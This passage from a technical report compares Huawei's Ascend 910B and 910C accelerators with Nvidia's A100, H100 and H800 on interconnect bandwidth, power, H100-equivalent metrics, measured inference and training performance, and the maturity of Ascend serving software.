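Huawei's one-way figure of 392 GB/s for the 910C is 87% of the H100's 450 GB/s. Using SemiAnalysis's 350 GB/s instead would make it 78%, though Nvidia's figure may also include some overhead. Mixing one-way and two-way totals distorts the comparison by a factor of two. The 910C appears to have only 44% of the H100's bandwidth if its one-way 392 GB/s is compared with the H100's two-way 900 GB/s, and 174% if its two-way 784 GB/s is compared with the H100's one-way 450 GB/s.

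*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power, gives 392 GB/s for HCCS, Huawei's link between 910Bs. The figure comes from a third party, and the paper doesn't say whether it covers one direction or both. It more likely covers both, because a single 910C die has exactly 392 GB/s in both directions combined, and the 910B is a single die of nearly the same kind. The 910B would then have 196 GB/s each way, or 65% of the A100's 300 GB/s. If 392 GB/s were the one-way figure, the 910B's link would be 31% faster than the A100's.

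Seven links are just enough to connect a chip directly to the seven others in an eight-chip server. If Huawei wires the 910B this way, each pair of chips shares only one link, which carries 28 GB/s each way. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 servers use switch chips instead, so any two GPUs can communicate at full NVLink speed, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

**The number of connected chips** is much higher for the 910C. A standard H100 server joins eight GPUs through NVLink, while Huawei's system joins 384 chips through two layers of switches. Zuo and colleagues describe the network as non-blocking, meaning the upper layer has enough capacity for every chip to use its links fully at once. In 2022, Nvidia announced a system connecting 256 H100s, but Patel and colleagues say the company never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

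Outside the 384-chip group, a 910C connects at 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s, each way, which is an eighth of its speed inside the group. The bandwidth between H100s drops similarly when a job needs more than eight chips.

The larger group helps some models much more than others. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to only a few of its many smaller subnetworks, or experts. Huawei's engineers put one expert on each of 320 dies, so 160 packages all exchange data constantly. An H100 cluster would send most of that traffic over the slower network between servers. A model that fits in one eight-chip server gains nothing from the other 376 chips, so the H100's 15% faster links matter more for it.

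### Power

Power is the least reliable part of the Ascend specifications. The A100 and H100 modules have official TDPs of 400 and up to 700 watts. The figures for Huawei's chips are these:

| Chip | Reported power (W) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019) | 310 | Huawei's launch specification |
| 910B | 400 | third-party estimate, original source unclear |
| 910C | 700 | online listing that attributes it to Huawei |

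Comparisons sometimes give the 2019 chip's 310 W for the 910B, which is the same kind of mix-up as the 320 TFLOPS figure.

The 400 W figure comes from *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, which credits a CSET teardown as compiled by the website flopper.io. But CSET took its figures from Huawei's documents, and a teardown couldn't have established the TDP. The figure is plausible for a die of this size, but this sourcing doesn't establish it as an official specification.

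The 700 W figure for the 910C comes from the EvoKernel listing, which also gives the wrong memory type and core count. Two 910Bs at 400 W each would need 800 W, and Huawei could lower that slightly by reducing the voltage or clock speed. A TDP of 700 to 800 W is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

SemiAnalysis's estimate for the whole 384-chip system, which Tom's Hardware reports as 559 kW including networking and storage, is the best available check on the 910C's TDP. That works out to 1.46 kW per chip. However, the total also covers 192 Kunpeng processors, 6,912 optical transceivers, cooling fans, losses in the power supplies and, in the layout Zuo and colleagues describe, 448 switch chips. The 910C's own TDP must therefore be well below 1.46 kW, but the total doesn't show how far below.

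The fair comparison is with a complete H100 server. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU DGX H100 at a maximum of 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per GPU. The Huawei system uses about 14% more power per chip. Because the 910C is also slower, the gap grows to roughly 60% per TFLOPS of peak matrix throughput, with the Huawei system using about 2.1 watts and the H100 server 1.3.

The real gap is probably smaller, because Huawei's total includes the switches and optics that connect 48 servers, while the DGX figure covers one server without the network that would connect it to others. Huawei's total is also an outside estimate, and the DGX figure is a manufacturer's maximum. The often-repeated claim that Huawei's system is 2.3 or 2.5 times less efficient compares it with the GB200 NVL72, a newer Nvidia system, so it is of little use for comparison with the H100.

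Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* provides a rough second check. It estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, with both 910Bs and 910Cs, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent. The 384-chip system comes to 1.9 kW per H100 equivalent, at 1.46 kW and 0.76 H100s per 910C. The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent because Epoch AI's estimate relies on assumptions about chip efficiency.

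### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's figure of 81,000 is in H100-equivalents, a unit that lets analysts add up different chips. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's total processing power, a measure from US export rules, by the H100's. Total processing power is peak dense throughput multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The H100's 989 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers gives about 15,800. Its 1,979 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers gives the same result, so a chip doesn't score higher merely for using a shorter format.

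For the 910C, 752 TFLOPS times 16 is about 12,000, or 0.76 of an H100. The other peak figures for the chip give between 0.72 and 0.81, the same as their FP16 ratios. The 910B3 and the A100 both come to 0.32. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a simpler method, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit throughput by the H100's. The results are nearly the same for these chips because their 8-bit speed is about double their 16-bit speed.

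The unit assumes that a 910C user can use 8-bit integers (INT8) whenever an H100 user runs FP8. A developer who can't convert a model to INT8 without losing accuracy has to run it in 16 bits on the 910C, which then counts as 0.38 of an H100 running FP8.

Epoch AI warns that the measure ignores memory, the number of connected chips, the type of work and the software. It can therefore overrate a chip with slow memory. The 910B4 counts as 0.28 of an H100, only 10% less than an A100, but it reads a model's weights at 39% of the A100's speed. The measure can also underrate a chip with fast memory. The Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100, but it has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with the H100's 3.35 TB/s, and could well generate text faster.

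## How much of the peak the chips deliver

Arithmetic, memory bandwidth or communication with other chips can limit a chip's speed, depending on the task. The 910C has about 72% of the H100's matrix throughput but 96% of its memory bandwidth, so even with equally good software, it should come closer to the H100 on tasks limited by memory bandwidth than on tasks limited by arithmetic.

### When memory is the limit

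The table compares the chips' ratios of peak FP16 throughput to memory bandwidth, below which memory is the limit.

| | A100 | H100 | 910B3 | 910B2 | 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, matrix units only (TFLOPS) | 312 | 989 | 295 | 354 | 708 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.04 | 3.35 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Operations per byte | 153 | 295 | 184 | 221 | 221 |

With the vector units included, the 910B2's 376 TFLOPS and the 910C's 752 TFLOPS both give 235.

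These ratios are also roughly the number of tokens a chip has to process together before arithmetic limits its speed. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a layer that processes 100 tokens at once does about 100 operations per byte of weights. The threshold is the same with 8-bit weights, because they take up half the space and the chip does twice as many operations per second.

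A 4,096-token prompt is far above the threshold for all five chips, so the speed of reading it should depend on arithmetic, which puts the 910C at 72% of the H100 and the 910B3 at 95% of the A100. When generating text for few users, a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, which puts the 910C at 96% of the H100 and the 910B3 at 78% of the A100.

Attention differs because each user's earlier text is separate data, so serving more users at once doesn't reduce the amount of data read per user. Liao and colleagues calculate about 1 operation per byte for the original form of attention and 8 for a common variant that shares stored data, both far below every chip's threshold. DeepSeek's compressed form reaches about 242, or 484 when the model processes two tokens per step. At 242, the 910C is just able to use all its matrix throughput, while memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 811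 TFLOPS. DeepSeek's models therefore suit the 910C better than the peak figures suggest.

### Single operations on the 910C

Zuo and colleagues measured individual operations on one die of a 910C. INT8 matrix multiplication ran at 77.4 to 82.7% of peak across six combinations of matrix sizes. It used at most 327 of the die's 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so arithmetic limited its speed. At that rate, two dies would deliver about 1,160 to 1,240 TOPS if the percentages refer to the 1,504 TOPS peak, or 1,100 to 1,170 TOPS if they refer to the peak of the matrix units alone.

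The attention test compared Huawei's program with DeepSeek's FlashMLA on an H800, the export version of the H100. The H800 matches the H100 in matrix throughput and memory bandwidth (3.35 TB/s), but *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on physics simulations, lists its NVLink speed as 400 GB/s in both directions combined, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100.

| | 910C | H800 | 910C relative to H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
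| Attention limited by arithmetic, share of peak | 65.4% | 66.7% | |
| – speed per package (TFLOPS) | 463–492 | 660 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Attention limited by memory, share of peak | 84.1% | 89.6% | |
| – speed per package (TB/s) | 2.69 | 3.00 | 0.90 |

The 910C speeds are based on the assumption that both dies perform like the tested one. The two chips reach similar shares of their peak speeds, so the ratios of those peaks predict these results quite well.

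Later in 2025, a new attention program by Liao and colleagues reached 614 TFLOPS on the same type of 910C. That is at least 25% faster than the earlier program and 93% of the H800's 660 TFLOPS.

Liao and colleagues also note that FlashMLA's 66.7% is 80% of the H800's "throttled" peak, meaning its peak at the lower clock speed it runs at under heavy load. That puts the H800's practical ceiling at about 825 TFLOPS instead of 989. If an H100 slows down in the same way, the 910C's 708 TFLOPS is 86% of the H100's practical ceiling. The 910C may throttle too, but by no more than about 13%, since it reached 614 TFLOPS.

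### Communication between chips

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the chips that hold the chosen experts ("dispatch") and then collects the results ("combine"). Zuo and colleagues timed both steps and compared their measurements with DeepSeek's published H800 results.

With 256 participants, each a single Ascend die or a single H800 GPU, dispatch took 152 microseconds on Huawei's system and 194 on Nvidia's. Combine took 149 microseconds on Huawei's system and 360 on Nvidia's. Each Ascend die moved 54 GB/s during dispatch and 103 GB/s during combine, while each H800 moved about 40 GB/s in both. Each of these Ascend packages has two dies, so the ratio of Huawei's bandwidth to Nvidia's is twice as large per package.

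The H800s used the network between servers, while the 910Cs used their scale-up links. This comparison is reasonable for 256 GPUs, because NVLink joins only the eight in a server, but less so for the smallest test, which had eight participants. There the H800s achieved 46 GB/s over the network, when they could have used NVLink at up to 200 GB/s each way. Each 910C die can send 196 GB/s, but with 256 participants, dispatch used 28% of that bandwidth and combine used 53%.

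### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues also ran a complete model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix384. Six groups of 16 chips processed prompts, and the other 160 generated text. The Nvidia results in their comparison came from DeepSeek and from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

| Per chip | 910C | H100, SGLang | H800, DeepSeek profile |
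|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts (tokens/s) | 5,655 | 6,288 | 7,839 |
| – with ideal load balancing, projected | 6,688 | 7,417 | |
| Generating text (tokens/s) | 1,943 | 2,172 | 2,325 |
| – requests handled at once | 96 | 128 | 128 |
| – time per token (ms) | 49.4 | about 55.6 | about 50.2 |

The 910C reached 90% of the H100's speed for prompts and 89% for generation. Both are well above the 72% that the arithmetic peaks would suggest, but the comparison depends heavily on which Nvidia result is used. DeepSeek's blog reports 4,026 tokens per second for prompts on an H800, which would put the 910C 40% ahead. Against the 7,839 in DeepSeek's profile, the 910C is 28% behind. Zuo and colleagues think the profile may reflect nearly ideal load balancing, and they project that the 910C would reach 85% of the profile's speed under those conditions.

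The generation results also differ in batch size, the number of requests a chip handles at once. A larger batch raises total output but makes each user wait longer. The 910C took 24.6 ms per token with 24 requests and 49.4 ms with 96. Extrapolating linearly to the H100's 55.6 ms gives about 114 requests and 2,050 tokens per second, or 94% of the H100's speed. This rough estimate suggests that the difference in batch size explains some of the gap. Generation speeds are hard to interpret without their time limits, since the same 910C managed eight requests and 538 tokens per second when limited to 15 ms per token.

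The large group of chips probably also helped. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. With 160 chips, 96 requests per chip and two tokens per request, each expert receives about 960 tokens per step on average, far above the 910C's threshold of 221. On a single eight-chip server with the same batch size per chip, each expert would receive about 48, so memory would limit the expert layers.

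The two tokens come from a technique in which the model drafts an extra token and then checks it. Huawei and SGLang both assumed in their tests that 70% of the drafted tokens would be correct, so neither generation speed was measured on ordinary traffic.

### Throughput per TFLOPS

Zuo and colleagues emphasize a different measure, tokens per second divided by peak throughput. On this measure, the 910C beats the H100 by 18% when processing prompts (3.76 versus 3.18) and by 17% when generating text (1.29 versus 1.10).

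The measure divides by the 910C's INT8 peak, including its vector units, and by the H100's FP8 peak. This is defensible because both are 8-bit peaks. The bigger problem is that a chip can score higher by having a lower peak. If a chip spends much of its time waiting for memory or for other chips, halving its peak would slow it down by less than half and so raise its score. Dividing generation speed by memory bandwidth instead reverses the order, with 607 tokens per second for each TB/s on the 910C and 648 on the H100.

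The Nvidia results also depend on two other teams' software, while Huawei's engineers tuned their system for this model and machine. The measure shows that Huawei's system wastes little of its hardware, but tokens per second per chip, along with price and power, are more useful for choosing between the chips.

### The missing FP8 format

The 910C has no FP8 hardware, so Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1 to INT8. Both formats use 8 bits per value, but INT8 values are evenly spaced, so a few extreme numbers can force a coarse scale on all the others. FP8 has finer steps near zero and represents a wide range of values better. Huawei's conversion searches for good scaling factors, evens out extreme values beforehand and leaves some sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits.

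Across 16 benchmarks, the INT8 version of this model scored at most 0.73 percentage points below DeepSeek's own service, and it scored higher on several. The main drawback is the extra engineering, which another team may have to repeat for its own model. A team that stays with 16-bit numbers gets half the peak throughput and needs twice as much memory for the weights as it would with INT8.

### The claim of 60% of an H100

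In the most widely quoted measurement, the 910C delivers 60% of the H100's inference performance (the speed at which it runs a trained model). News reports attribute the figure to DeepSeek. It circulated in early 2025, before Huawei's engineers published their results.

DeepSeek research reportedly suggests that the Ascend 910C delivers 60% of the H100's inference performance. In the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Qi traced this claim to an article on AGIHunt, an account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, and gave the figure as "up to 60 percent" in "reasoning tasks". Chinese uses the same word for reasoning and inference, so the original probably meant inference in general. TrendForce cited the same account. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* gave no model, batch size or number format, but added that hand-tuned software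 could improve the result. According to xpu.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void*, the DeepSeek reports behind the claim have since disappeared. Tom's Hardware still repeated the figure in 2026 as the result of earlier DeepSeek testing.

xpu.pub considers 60% consistent with the chips' 16-bit peaks, but those give 72 to 76%. Untuned software could explain the difference, and so could an H100 running FP8 against a 910C running 16-bit numbers. Without the test conditions nobody can tell. Huawei's results of roughly 90% come from the manufacturer, but they at least state the model, the batch size and the time per token, so they are better evidence.

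### Measurements of the 910B

The 910B runs close to its peak when multiplying large, regular matrices. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) reports about 63 TFLOPS for 32-bit matrix multiplication on a 910B3 with Huawei's standard library. Xue and colleagues list the 910B's peak for that format as 73.7 TFLOPS, so the chip reached about 85% of its peak.

The 910B delivers much less of its peak on irregular matrices. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 910B with a peak of 376 TFLOPS on about 80,000 matrix shapes of the kind recommendation systems use. Huawei's library averaged 71.5 TFLOPS, or 19% of peak. The paper's own software, which picks a method for each shape, averaged 91 TFLOPS.

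For one large but awkward shape, they cut the time from 3,246 to 1,091 microseconds, which raised throughput from about 89 to 263 TFLOPS. Most of the gain came from padding the data so that rows started at convenient memory addresses, and from loading the next block while the chip processed the current one. In another case, the library had used only one of the chip's 24 cores. Some of the team work at Huawei. The team didn't run the shapes on an A100, which would also fall short of its peak on many of them.

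*AscSpMM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Xi'an Jiaotong University, compares a 910B3 with the older, 40 GB version of the A100. The two chips have similar peaks and almost the same memory bandwidth. The researchers multiplied matrices made up mostly of zeros, which is useful for analyzing networks and for some pruned models. On average, their program on the 910B3 ran 5.82 times as fast as cuSPARSE, Nvidia's standard library for this work, on the A100.

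Li and colleagues describe their program as only competitive with the best specialized software for Nvidia's chips, so its nearly sixfold lead over an A100 doesn't mean the 910B3 itself is that much faster. The program was also 19.92 times as fast as an earlier one on the same Ascend chip. *Ascend-SpMM* (2026) reports similar gains of 12.7 to 20.6 times over the best earlier Ascend software. For unusual operations like this one, the program matters far more than the small hardware difference between a 910B3 and an A100.

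A more useful test would train or run the same ordinary language model on both chips, with well-tuned software on each. There seem to be no independent results from such a test.

### Training on the 910C

The best-documented training run used the 910C. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Huawei took part in the work, which used at least 1,000 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware.

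Utilization rose from 11.67% with the publicly available setup to 34.22% after the team reorganized the work and rewrote slow operations. This measure counts only the arithmetic the model needs, as a share of the chips' peak. With a peak of 708 to 800 TFLOPS per package, 34.22% is about 240 to 270 TFLOPS.

The main problem lay outside matrix multiplication, since the matrix units were busy about 95% of the time during the experts' multiplications. Communication made up 52.2% of the time the devices spent on all operations in the team's profile. One step of DeepSeek's new attention method took 16.9% of the computing time while doing little arithmetic. The chip also had to start more than 200,000 separate operations per training step, 58% of which lasted less than 20 microseconds.

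The result shows that a large training job can run on 910Cs at a respectable speed. It doesn't show how the 910C compares with the H100, because the model is new and unusually complicated, and an H100 cluster would also lose time to communication and small operations.

### Two dies with 64 GB each

The package design causes some of that communication, because each of the two devices that software sees in a 910C has 20% less memory than an H100. In the Shenzhen run, memory use peaked at 51.7 to 54.6 GB per device. The team explains that a simple setup would have to split individual matrices across four devices to fit the model, and that each split adds communication. The team also rejected one schedule for overlapping work because that schedule needed too much memory per device.

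To a programmer, a 910C is therefore more like two A100-class chips than one slightly slower H100. Each die has 13% more matrix throughput than an A100 but 22% less memory bandwidth and 20% less memory. The split into two dies matters little for a service that already spreads a model over hundreds of dies, as Huawei's does. It matters more for a model that fits in one H100 but not in one die's 64 GB, because the two dies then have to exchange data for every token.

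### Software outside Huawei's own tests

In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes running two models from the DeepSeek-V4-Flash family with vLLM-Ascend, the Ascend version of a popular open-source serving program. The server had 16 "Ascend 910" devices with 64 GB each. Yu doesn't specify which version of the 910, so they could be 16 910Bs or the 16 dies of eight 910Cs.

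Yu had to make twelve changes to the software's source code before both models ran correctly. Several faults appeared only when real requests arrived, after a startup that had looked normal. Under sustained load the devices sometimes crashed with memory-address errors, so Yu added a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. One model's total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. With six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

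Yu also had to turn off features that speed up serving. The safest setup did not draft extra tokens, a technique that had raised generation speed by 6 to 49% in Huawei's own tests. Customers who use the standard software may therefore get much less from the same hardware than Huawei's engineers did.

Yu chose demanding models, and simpler ones should cause less trouble. Yu also used only one version of the software, and later versions may fix many of the faults. The speed measurements were coarse. Both models eventually gave correct results, and the one that handles images matched or exceeded its reference scores on two benchmarks.
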